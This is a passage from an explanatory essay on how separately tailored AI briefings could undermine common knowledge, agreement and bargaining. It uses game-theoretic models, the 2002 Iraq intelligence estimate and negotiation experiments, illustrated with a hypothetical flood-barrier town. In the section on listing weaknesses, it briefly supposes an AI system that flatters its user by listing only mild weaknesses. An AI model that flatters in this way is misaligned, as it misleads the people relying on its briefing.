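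AI briefings may also divide people less than feeds and search results do. In the Google study, partisans diverged mainly in which results they clicked. Someone who asks a chatbot usually gets one answer instead of ten links, so they have less chance to pick the most agreeable source. That answer is often accurate even when the user would prefer a different one. In the experiment with simulated political characters, ChatGPT still answered the right-wing populist's question about illegal voting with a direct no most of the time. Such a user might never have searched for a fact-check. Many chatbot users also rely on the same few models, which could make their information more alike, though that carries its own risk.

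The trials by Luettgau and colleagues are among the few that test this directly. The researchers found that people learned about equally well from chatbots and search engines, and they also compared the tools' effects on political opinions. Researching an issue made participants somewhat more likely to agree with progressive statements and less likely to agree with conservative ones, by almost the same amount with either tool. Trust in institutions, experts and the media also changed similarly in both groups, as did measured extremism. But the extremism measure counted only people whose answers crossed 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so it would have missed someone who became more extreme by moving from 5 to 7. The researchers also assigned participants their topics, so the results can't show which questions partisans would ask a chatbot on their own.

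Most people also have other sources. In a survey of 2,499 eligible voters just after the UK's 2024 general election, Luettgau and colleagues found that 54% had got political information from television in the previous four weeks and 9% from AI chatbots. Chatbot use has grown since then, but a voter whose briefing leaves out a major national story will probably still hear about it elsewhere. Other sources help less with local and technical decisions. No television channel is likely to report that the barrier would raise the water by ten centimetres outside 60 homes, and a one-page briefing may be the only account of the study that many people in the town read.

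## Why it matters to know what others have been told

Someone whose only source on the flood barrier is a one-page briefing usually doesn't know what her neighbours' briefings contain. This can do harm even if every briefing lists the same facts. Game theorists use the idea of common knowledge to explain why.

### Common knowledge and the email game

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines the idea mathematically and gives the example of two people who are both present when something happens and see each other there. If the chief engineer reads out the river level at a council meeting, it becomes common knowledge among the councillors. If she emails it to each of them separately, they may all know the level without knowing who else has opened the email.

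*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose the mayor and the opposition leader must each decide whether to call for an emergency flood tax. If the river is dangerous and both call for the tax, each gains 2 points in the polls. Anyone who calls for it alone, or when the river is safe, loses 3 points. Staying quiet changes nothing. The river has a 49% chance of being dangerous, and only the mayor's computer gets the reading.

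If the river is dangerous, the mayor's computer automatically emails the opposition leader's. Her computer confirms receipt, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each politician can then see how many emails their own computer sent.

If the mayor's computer has sent nothing, he knows the river is safe and stays quiet. If the opposition leader's computer has sent nothing, she has received no email. Either the river is safe, or it is dangerous and the first email got lost. The second case has a chance of only 0.49%, so she is 99% sure the river is safe and stays quiet too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts from the same 51–49 odds.

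Suppose the mayor's computer has sent one email and received no reply. He knows the river is dangerous, but either his email or the opposition leader's confirmation got lost. His email is slightly more likely (50.3%) to be the lost one, because her computer can only confirm an email that arrives. If she never got it, she will stay quiet. He would lose about half a point on average by calling for the tax, so he stays quiet too. If her computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, she faces the same odds that the mayor never got it, so she also stays quiet. The same argument applies for any larger number of messages.

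On average, about 100 emails go out before the exchange stops. By then both politicians know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, yet neither acts. If they had heard the reading in the same room, they could both have called for the tax.

Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical, and real politicians would probably act after two or three confirmations. The result also requires the loss from acting alone to be larger than the gain from acting together. But according to *Faulty Communication*, it still holds with more realistic timing and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A council that talks only in party meetings and corridors could be such a group. Two people with private briefings may know even less about each other than the mayor knows about the recipient of his one unanswered email, because neither has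 sent anything.

### What people can learn from each other's conclusions

The mayor and the opposition leader could tell each other what they now believe. Aumann proved that under certain conditions this must end in agreement. If two people have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they receive any information, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if the two have read completely different things.

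The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the mayor and the opposition leader. The mayor's possible briefings divide this set into pieces. If it is common knowledge that he puts the chance that the barrier is worth building at 70%, then he would give 70% in every piece, so the chance across the whole set is also 70%. The opposition leader's possible briefings divide the set differently, but the same argument applies to her figure. There is only one overall chance across the set that the barrier is worth building, so the two figures must match.

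Two people can know each other's figures and still disagree, as another example in Aumann's paper shows. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and the barrier is worth building in situations 1 and 4. The mayor learns from his briefing whether the town is in one of the first two situations or one of the last two. The opposition leader learns from hers only whether it is in situation 4. In situation 1, he puts the chance that the barrier is worth building at 50% and she puts it at 33%, and each can work out the other's figure. But she can't rule out situation 3, in which he would not know whether her figure was 33% or 100%, so her figure is not common knowledge.

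If she now says "33%" aloud, she tells him a number he already knew, but it becomes common knowledge that the town is not in situation 4. He answers "50%". He would now have said "0%" in situation 3, so she can rule out that situation too. Only situations 1 and 2 remain, so she moves to 50%.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people share a prior and each has a finite number of possible pieces of information, they will eventually agree on an event's probability by taking turns announcing their estimates. They can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree, because each repetition can rule out some possibilities about what the speaker knows.

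Outsiders can't tell much from a stand-off. *Rational Dialogues* (2023) shows that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation. The only exception is when one person claims to be completely certain and the other does not immediately agree. If a journalist hears the mayor keep repeating 75% and the opposition leader keep repeating 25%, the transcript alone doesn't prove that either of them is stubborn.

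People can also agree without having learned what they could from each other. A LessWrong review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private. Both put the chance that their numbers match at one in six, and they learn nothing by announcing this. If they named their numbers instead, they would know whether they matched. The paper proves that such cases are rare. If the dice were slightly uneven, for example, Alice's exact probability would depend on her roll and would reveal it. But this requires exact figures, and politicians who say "probably" or "about one in six" reveal much less.

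### What private briefings do to the assumptions

These results need a common prior, honest announcements and a known information structure, in which each person knows what the other could have learned in every possible situation.

A common prior is doubtful even without AI. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. Formally, whatever a chatbot tells someone counts as information and doesn't change their prior. In practice, months of slightly slanted answers could leave the mayor with a belief whose source he has forgotten. He then can't tell the opposition leader what the belief is based on, so for her it works much like a different prior.

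People also lied about their beliefs before chatbots. An opposition leader who wants a concession may say 5% when she believes the figure is 11%. A private briefing makes this harder to catch, because the mayor doesn't know what she read and so can't judge whether it could plausibly have led her to believe 5%.

Differently framed briefings most undermine the assumption that everyone knows how each person gets their information. Aumann argues that this assumption loses no generality, since a complete description of a situation includes how each person got their information. That holds mathematically, but nobody in the town can supply the description. The mayor often can't tell how his own AI system chose its findings, let alone how the opposition leader's system chose hers.

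Aumann's coin example shows why it matters to know how much evidence is behind another person's estimate. Two people start with no idea how biased a coin is, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one third. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to one half. But three heads and a tail also give two thirds, and three tails and a head also give one third. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to their own evidence. In theory, further exchanges will still bring them to agreement, but only because Aumann assumes they started with the same beliefs about how many tosses each was likely to see.

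### Why people need to compare findings

Overlap between briefings causes a similar problem. In the ten-findings example, the mayor's page has four favourable findings and one unfavourable one, which at face value gives him odds of 8 to 1. The opposition leader's page has the reverse, which gives her odds of 1 to 8. If they combine their conclusions by multiplying these odds, they get 1 to 1, or 50%.

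This is correct if the pages have no finding in common, because together they then cover the whole study. But suppose the unfavourable finding on the mayor's page, say the 60 homes across the river, is also on the opposition leader's page. Together the pages now contain five favourable findings and four unfavourable ones, which should give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying the odds still gives 50%, because it counts the 60 homes twice. When both people start at even odds, the correct rule is

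combined odds = (his odds × her odds) / (odds from the shared findings alone).

The 60 homes alone would give odds of 1 to 2, and dividing 1 by one half gives 2. If the pages instead shared only her one favourable finding, the combined odds would be 1 to 2, or 33%. In all three cases the mayor announces 89% and the opposition leader announces 11%, so the announcements can't show which case they are in. They have to put the pages side by side. (The full study does support 50%, but when the 60 homes are on both pages, multiplication gets there by luck. The finding it counts twice happens to be exactly as strong as the unfavourable one that both pages leave out.)

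Even perfect reasoning can't fully make up for not knowing what others have been told. The LessWrong review describes two people who may have seen the same flip of a biased coin, and the same numbers apply to two residents of the town. Engineers have run two tests of the ground under the barrier, each with a 90% chance of being right. Each resident's briefing reports one of the tests, picked at random. Both report good news, so each resident is 90% sure that the ground is sound. If they exchange only these figures, both should move to about 94%. If they compare briefings, they will learn whether they read about the same test. They should stay at 90% if they did and move to 99% if they didn't.

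People may also disagree because they combine several kinds of evidence into one opinion. *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) presents a model and an experiment in which this happens when people form a one-dimensional opinion from two-dimensional information. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that such disagreements can persist even when everyone knows about them. A view on the barrier, for example, depends on both the river and the town's finances. When the opposition leader says 11%, the mayor can't tell whether the leader is worried about the river or the finances.

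### How private messages can win a vote

So far nobody has tried to mislead anyone. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, models a candidate who can leave things out but can't say anything false. For example, a challenger for mayor might plan to change how the town manages the river. Plans range from −1, which gives the opposite bank the most protection, to +1, which gives the old town the most, and the current policy is at 0. Voters on the opposite bank would most like −0.2, and voters in the old town would most like +0.4. The challenger needs both groups. At the start, voters consider every plan equally likely.

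If everyone has the same information, the challenger can't win. In this example, voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between a policy and their ideal, so they will vote for an unknown plan only if its average position is on their side of zero. When all voters hold the same belief about the plan, they expect the same average position, which can't be on both sides of zero.

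Private messages remove this obstacle. The challenger tells voters on the opposite bank that the plan is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells voters in the old town that it is between −0.4 and 0.8. Each range is just attractive enough to the voters who hear it. Both statements are true whenever the plan is between −0.4 and 0.2, so the challenger wins 30% of the time instead of never. In nearly all of these cases, one of the two groups would have preferred the current policy if it had known the exact plan.

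A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with either message. In Titova's model, the method depends on verifiable facts and wouldn't work with empty promises. It also requires that only the challenger sends private messages and that voters don't compare them, so Titova recommends publishing all campaign advertisements. If they aren't published, the people most likely to object to a message may never see it, which is the problem Milano and colleagues identified in targeted advertising.

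Heese and Lauermann (2025), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, reach a more extreme result. In their main model, some voters always support one side. The rest want the barrier only if it is worth building, but they differ in how sure they need to be. Each voter has a little private information. In a large electorate with no other information, the majority almost always chooses correctly, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Adding public messages, or private messages that are independent of one another, doesn't change this. But a sender whose private messages are correlated can bring about any result, including the wrong choice every time.

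The sender follows a rule that the voters know. Almost always, everyone gets a correct message, either "worth building" or "not worth building". On rare occasions, nearly everyone gets a message with no information, and a few people get the opposite of the truth. A voter's choice matters only if the others are tied, and a tie is much more likely when most people have received an empty message than when they have all received the same clear one. A voter who reads "worth building" therefore reasons that if her vote matters, her message is probably false, so she votes against the barrier. If everyone reasons this way, the town chooses the wrong option even when every voter has received a correct message.

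Few real voters think about ties like this, but the method doesn't need all of them to. In one of Heese and Lauermann's numerical examples, 40% of 199 voters ignore the possibility of a tie, and the sender still almost always succeeds. In another, with just 11 voters, the sender has a 93% chance of getting the group to choose a fixed policy. But the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which the majority chooses correctly, so the model shows that the sender could succeed without showing that this is likely.

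Both models also require a sender with a goal. The Princeton audit found a slight tilt towards each user's own party, which doesn't serve any single goal. A political party that ran its own chatbot would be much closer to Titova's challenger. Heese and Lauermann add that uncertainty about the quality of other people's information, which drives their result, can arise without anyone designing it.

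### When everyone leans on the same source

If private messages are risky, giving everyone the same public one seems like the safe choice. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that this can do harm too. In their model, people want to be close to the truth but also close to one another. A councillor may want to be right about the flood risk, for instance, without straying far from her party. Everyone sees a public signal *y*, and each person has a private signal *x*. The precision of a signal, which is higher when it contains less noise, is α for the public one and β for the private ones. If *r* is the weight that people put on matching others, from 0 to 1, each person chooses

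a = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

When *r* is 0, people weight the private and public signals by their precision alone. As *r* rises, they rely less on the private signal, because the public one is a better guide to what everyone else will do. If the signals are equally precise and *r* is one half, people give the public signal two thirds of the weight instead of half. Any error in it then affects everybody, and private knowledge that could have corrected the error goes partly unused. Morris and Shin mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile.

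The effect of a public signal depends heavily on how precise it is relative to the private ones. If *r* is three quarters, a public signal a tenth as precise as each private one makes the average squared error about a third larger than with no public signal, but an equally precise one makes it about a third smaller.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, read the model as an argument for transparency, since more public information is good "except in very special circumstances". The algebra supports this reading, because a slightly more precise public signal does harm only if people care more about matching others than about the truth and the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as the private ones. In a reply with the same main title, Morris, Shin and Tong called his comment an important contribution that opened a debate about how much the effect matters in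 practice. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found in a broader class of models that people respond more strongly to public information when they gain from acting alike, which makes the overall outcome more volatile.

A competent public summary of the consultant's study would be far more precise than most residents' own impressions of the river, so it should normally help. It is riskier where many people have good knowledge of their own. If the summary gave the wrong height for the old town's river wall, the people who live beside the wall would know better, but some might still go along with it because they expect everyone else to.

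### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies gave two audiences different accounts of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Members of Congress could read a classified National Intelligence Estimate of more than 90 pages. A few days later, the CIA published an unclassified white paper. Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq the following week.

Many sentences in the two documents were nearly identical, but the white paper dropped much of the doubt. The classified estimate introduced its main conclusions with phrases such as "we judge", while the white paper stated them as facts. The white paper also gave a figure for Iraq's stockpile of chemical weapons but omitted the estimate's caveat that the agencies had little specific information about it.

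The white paper also left out dissent or made it anonymous. In the classified estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to build nuclear weapons. The bureau and the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, both doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The white paper mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name the agencies, so readers couldn't judge the doubters' expertise. It omitted Air Force intelligence's dissent from the judgement that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

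The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined both documents in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. It concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, who could not see the more carefully worded version. It criticised the white paper for leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies and the Air Force's view of the drones. It also found that the white paper's wording on biological weapons suggested a greater threat to the US homeland than the classified estimate did.

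Members of Congress who read both versions could see the differences but could not discuss the classified parts in public. Someone who read only the white paper had no reason to ask about the drones, because nothing in it suggested that anyone disagreed.

It is hard to say how much this affected the vote for war. Access to the fuller version did not make it common knowledge even within Congress. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the estimate's five-page summary.

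Publishing the whole estimate would have shown the public where the agencies disagreed, and the dissenters turned out to be right about both the tubes and the drones. It still would not have given the country an accurate baseline. The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

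## What differently briefed parties do when they bargain

Congress could authorise the war in Iraq by majority vote, whatever its members had read. In a negotiation either side can refuse, so a false belief on one side can be enough to prevent a deal. Economists have a simple model of how far apart the two sides' beliefs can be before a deal becomes impossible.

### How much disagreement a deal can survive

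Suppose the town builds the flood barrier, and the resident across the river sues for €100,000 over damage to her house. She will win either the full amount or nothing. Let p₁ be her estimate of the chance that she will win, p₂ the town's estimate of the same chance, J the amount at stake, and C₁ and C₂ what each side would spend on a trial. She expects to gain p₁J − C₁ from a trial, so she won't settle for less. The town expects a trial to cost it p₂J + C₂, so it won't pay more. A deal exists only if her minimum is no higher than the town's maximum, which means that

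(p₁ − p₂) × J ≤ C₁ + C₂.

If a trial would cost each side €10,000, a gap of more than 20 percentage points between their estimates rules out a deal. With estimates of 60% and 50%, the resident would accept €50,000 and the town would pay up to €60,000, so they could settle anywhere between those amounts. If each side instead got an AI briefing as selective as the two pages on the barrier, and their estimates moved to 89% and 11%, she would want at least €79,000 and the town would pay at most €21,000. A trial would have to cost each of them at least €39,000 for a deal to be possible. Even if both allowed perfectly for the selection and moved to 69% and 31%, the gap would be 38 points, nearly twice the maximum that allows a deal when a trial costs each side €10,000.

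The direction of the difference matters as much as its size. If the two sides swapped briefings, she would settle for €1,000 and the town would pay up to €99,000, so both would accept any amount in between. Chance differences between briefings would sometimes make a deal harder and sometimes easier, but briefings that favour each reader's own side always make it harder.

The model assumes that people bargain based on what they predict will happen if talks fail. *Let's Not Make a Deal*, a study of California cases in which settlement talks had failed, quotes the legal scholars Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud, who wrote that every theory of pretrial bargaining assumes this to some degree.

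In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used the same logic to explain war. Because fighting is costly, under broad conditions there is a settlement both states would prefer. Rational leaders can still miss it if they have private information about their own strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or if they can't credibly promise to keep to the deal. Separate AI briefings could add to the first problem by giving each government more beliefs that the other can't see. They have little to do with the second, since two governments with identical briefings could still fight because neither trusts the other's promises.

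### The same 27 pages

Giving both sides the same briefing may not resolve their disagreement, because people often read the same evidence as favouring their own side, a tendency called self-serving bias. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) describe a classic study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched the same film of a rough football game between their teams. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as by Princeton, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each team.

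Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether this bias can prevent a settlement in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). The economist David Autor describes their method in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). The two participants in each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, and both knew that their pages were identical. Each participant guessed how much a real judge, who had read the same material, had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the award.

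The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with every $10,000 in the case worth one real dollar. Every five minutes both sides submitted a sealed offer. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint, and if not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and tried again. Pairs who never settled got the judge's award of $30,560.

The researchers varied only when people learned their role. Some knew from the start whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the pages and made their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often. Earlier experiments had shown only that negotiators with more biased predictions were less likely to settle, which could mean that stubborn people expect more and concede less. Here the researchers randomly assigned when people learned their role, so stubbornness can't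 explain this result.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same case. In it, 26 pairs of business students negotiated in the ordinary way, knowing their roles from the start. On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than the defendants did, and 65% of the pairs settled. Across the whole study, which also included 23 pairs who did an extra exercise, the gap in predictions averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that didn't.

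Among the ten, a pair with the average gap of $41,800 could have settled at the start, because going all the way to the judge cost a pair $50,000 in fees. But each failed round used up $10,000 of those fees. After one failure, only $40,000 was left to save, and such a pair no longer had any deal that both sides would prefer to the judge. Two sides who start with very different beliefs may therefore have only a short time in which a deal is possible, and they may waste it on opening offers.

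The size of the effect of knowing one's role is less clear. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, shifted much of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, and found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. The direction of the original result seems more trustworthy than its size.

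The evidence that a role changes people's predictions is stronger. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann reports a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued a Supreme Court case on insider trading. Most had no more than half an hour to read about 1,200 words and then ten minutes to argue. More than half of those assigned to the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the other side. Students who played the judge fell in between. Because the students did not have to reach a settlement, the exercise does not show whether their diverging predictions would make bargaining harder.

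Professional negotiators also select their facts. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked which other districts made a fair comparison, both sides showed a self-serving bias, which was related to failed negotiations. Each side can quote accurate salaries from the districts it prefers, much as two briefings can quote different findings from one study. Autor notes that the field study was not an experiment and that some answers may have been tactical.

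Reading the same text therefore doesn't guarantee that people will form the same beliefs. If the mayor and the opposition leader read the same page about the barrier, they would already know which side they were on, like the pairs who settled less often in 1995. Selective briefings would probably add to the bias, because one-sided evidence shifts the predictions even of people who have no side. These experiments can't show how much they would add, because none of them gave the two sides different texts.

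### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

After the case materials, the 23 pairs who did the extra exercise in *Creating Convergence* read a short note saying that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs. Of these pairs, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the others. The gap between their predictions averaged $4,676, against $21,783 for the other pairs, and their combined legal fees averaged $13,478, against $27,308. Individual pairs still disagreed about the award, but the defendant expected the higher figure about as often as the plaintiff did.

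Making the list seems to matter more than knowing about the bias. In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues told participants about the bias, but this had no effect on their predictions or settlements. Participants expected the other side to be biased and thought they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two semesters to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", and their predictions were just as biased as the other students'.

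The result comes from 49 pairs of business students, and some of them may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. But the exercise takes little effort, and an AI system could easily put it at the end of a briefing. It might work less well if the system listed the weaknesses itself. The students had to think of them, whereas the mayor could skim the system's list and forget it. A system that flatters its user might also list only mild ones.

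A negotiator could also be wary of doing the exercise alone. If the resident lists her weaknesses and her estimate falls from 89% to 60%, the least she will accept falls from €79,000 to €50,000. That helps her if 89% was wrong, because she avoids an expensive trial she might lose. But if the town's lawyer suggested it, she might reasonably suspect him of trying to talk her down. Both sides did the exercise in the experiment, and a rule that applies to both would be easier to accept.

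### When exchanging information helps

The two sides could instead show each other their briefings, but negotiators often avoid this. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that both sides share the gains from openness, but whoever discloses something bears the whole risk that the other will exploit it. A buyer who urgently needs a product will hide her deadline until the price is fixed, because the seller could use it to charge more.

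This caution can hurt both sides even when they want the same thing. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis of 32 studies in which negotiators who preferred the same outcome on some issue still failed to get it in about one agreement in five, because neither side knew that the other wanted it too. The risk of disclosure also changes over time. In an auction experiment they describe, suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best for a project. Only 42% of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so could drive down the price, but 94% of winners did so afterwards. A neutral go-between can also reduce the risk. In Yang and Nyarko's own experiment, most pairs accepted an improved deal from an AI system that had interviewed both sides in confidence.

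If the two sides share everything they know, the effect depends on the kind of information, as Loewenstein and Moore (2004) found in a bargaining experiment reported in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*. Sharing information with only one obvious interpretation brought the two sides' expectations together and sped up settlement. When people could interpret the information in several ways, sharing it drove their expectations further apart and delayed settlement, apparently because each side found something in it to support its own case.

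Thompson and Loewenstein had found something similar in a simulated wage dispute. They gave 21 pairs of business students the same five-page description of a small steel company, then privately asked each student what wage a neutral outsider would consider fair. Those playing the union answered $10.61 on average, and those playing management answered $10.46. Pairs whose answers were further apart had longer strikes.

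The average strike cost each side more than the disputed 15 cents was worth. It lasted 7.4 days, which under the rules of the exercise cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. Winning the whole 15 cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. In a second experiment, extra background information about the dispute made the two sides' views of fairness more biased. Participants also remembered more of the facts that favoured their own position.

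An older experiment that Thompson and Loewenstein describe shows how a single shared fact can create a dispute. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of winning a prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. An even split was the obvious answer as long as the $5 player didn't know about the $20 prize. When the $5 player did know, they argued for 80 tickets, which would give each player expected winnings of $4, while the $20 player still wanted 50. They reached agreement less often than when the $5 player didn't know the other prize.

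These findings complicate the theory that people who keep exchanging estimates will eventually agree. Real negotiators may draw opposite conclusions from the same number. In the flood-barrier town, the two sides can safely exchange yesterday's reading from the river gauge. The consultant's forecast is riskier because its range is so wide that the opposition leader could quote one end and the mayor the other, each citing a document the other side has already accepted as genuine. Agreeing beforehand on which figure in the forecast the deal will use would help.

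### What AI advice changes

Experiments with AI advice have mostly studied how people make deals, not what they believe. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and only that player knew what the chips were worth to them. Players took turns to propose a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" recommended a move, a "coach" commented on the player's own draft, and a "delegate" made the move for the player. Players could always choose to act without the AI.

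In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the delegate did 8.4 percentage points better, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help. The advisor and the coach made no detectable difference. Yet 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor if they played again, while only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

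The advisor is the closest of the three to a briefing, and players often didn't follow it. They used it for 55% of their proposals and changed its suggestion in 29% of those cases, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, they kept their original decision to accept or decline an offer 96% of the time. Time pressure may explain part of this, since the model took about ten seconds to answer and each proposal had a one-minute limit.

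The advice in this game could hardly have changed players' factual beliefs about their own chips, because the rules fixed what each chip was worth to each player. At most, it could help them guess what the others wanted. In the settlement model, this is like helping both sides find a deal without changing their estimates of how the trial would go.

In NegoAI's podcast episode *AI meets Negotiation Expertise*, Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, describes much larger gains in a study of 120 executives in simulated business deals. When both sides used a language model, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than without one, and buyers' and sellers' gains differed by only 2.2%. When only one side had a model, buyers who used it gained 48.2% more than their counterparts, and sellers who used it gained 40.6% more. If these figures are roughly right, no negotiator will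 want to be the one without an AI system, and separate systems will spread whether or not they are good for the shared factual baseline.

The episode is weaker evidence than a full report of the experiment, and Rana also promotes a website about negotiating with AI. The episode also gives conflicting accounts of information sharing, the question most relevant to fragmentation. According to Rana's description, the gains came despite less information sharing between the two sides, but according to a summary of the study that Claude wrote for the episode, information sharing was 28.7% higher. Both can't be right about the same comparison, so the study doesn't yet show whether negotiators with their own AI systems share more or less information with each other. The study measured deals, and the episode mentions no test of what the executives believed.

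In another experiment, described by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, negotiators receive suggested chat messages while they bargain, in either warm or dominant wording. This also tests tactics. To find out whether AI briefings make settlement harder, researchers could rerun the motorcycle case with a separate assistant for each side and compare the two sides' predictions of the judge's award. If the gap between the predictions grew, the settlement model would imply fewer deals, unless better tactics offset the wider gap.

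### Can different accounts help two sides agree?

Diplomats sometimes reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, whose English text called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories and Arab governments took it to mean all of them, so a clearer text would probably not have passed.

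Vagueness can help even when everyone wants to cooperate. In *Ignorance is bliss*, Agranov and Schotter ran an experiment in which players gained by coordinating but preferred different outcomes, because some favoured one player over another. An announcer who wanted the group to do well could sometimes help by being vague, which hid how unequal the gains were. If two neighbourhoods have to follow the same evacuation plan, for example, "both will be safer" may win more support than a table showing that one gains twenty minutes and the other two.

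People also accept worse offers when they can't be sure that the other side knew the offer was unfair. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports that sellers with high costs were more likely to accept a buyer's offer when the buyer didn't know those costs. Earlier experiments in which one or both players didn't know how much there was to divide generally found lower offers and higher acceptance rates. In these experiments, people agreed more often when they shared less information, but partly because they settled for less. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't by itself show that private briefings are harmless.

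Another proposal is to keep the facts the same but fit the message to each side's moral values, which psychologists call moral reframing. The opposition leader cares about thrift, so her briefing could begin with the repair bills that the barrier would spare future taxpayers. A briefing for a councillor who cares about solidarity could begin with the 900 families in the old town. The two would still share the same facts as long as both briefings included all six findings, with the same numbers and uncertainty.

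The closest test with AI involved tone more than moral values. In an experiment that Yang and Nyarko summarise, a language model rephrased one person's messages during a heated political conversation. The other person had a better experience, and neither person changed their views. This is encouraging for anyone who wants calmer negotiations without manipulation, but it doesn't show that reframing leads to deals.

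Ambiguity in a treaty also differs from a conflict between private briefings, because both governments can see the vague phrase and their lawyers usually know that the other side reads it differently. They have chosen to leave the question open. Suppose the town and the resident agree that the barrier's gates will close "when flooding is likely", and each asks an AI system what this means. The mayor reads that it means a 20% chance of flooding, and the resident reads that it means 60%, so neither realises that the question is open. Both will sign, and they will discover the disagreement when the river rises.

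## What differently briefed groups do when they deliberate

Groups whose members have read different things often fail to put the facts together, even when everybody is trying to help. A negotiator may have good reasons to hide facts from the other side, but the failure also occurs in committees, whose members often want the same outcome and should be happy to share what they know.

### When no member can see the best option alone

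Suppose three councillors must decide whether to build a flood barrier. The evidence consists of eleven equally strong findings, seven in favour (F1 to F7) and four against (A1 to A4). Each councillor has read a different AI briefing.

| | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | F1, F2, F3 | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| Councillor 2 | F1, F4, F5 | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| Councillor 3 | F1, F6, F7 | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
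| All three together | F1 to F7 | A1, A2, A3, A4 |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool facts that each holds alone. By the same arithmetic as in the ten-findings example, each councillor should put the odds that the barrier is worth building at 1 to 2, or 33%, so a vote without discussion would go three to nil against it. All eleven findings together give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

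Exchanging conclusions would make things worse. Multiplying the three councillors' odds gives 1 to 8, or 11%, because it counts their five shared findings three times. They can reach 89% only by telling each other about the six findings that are each known to only one councillor.

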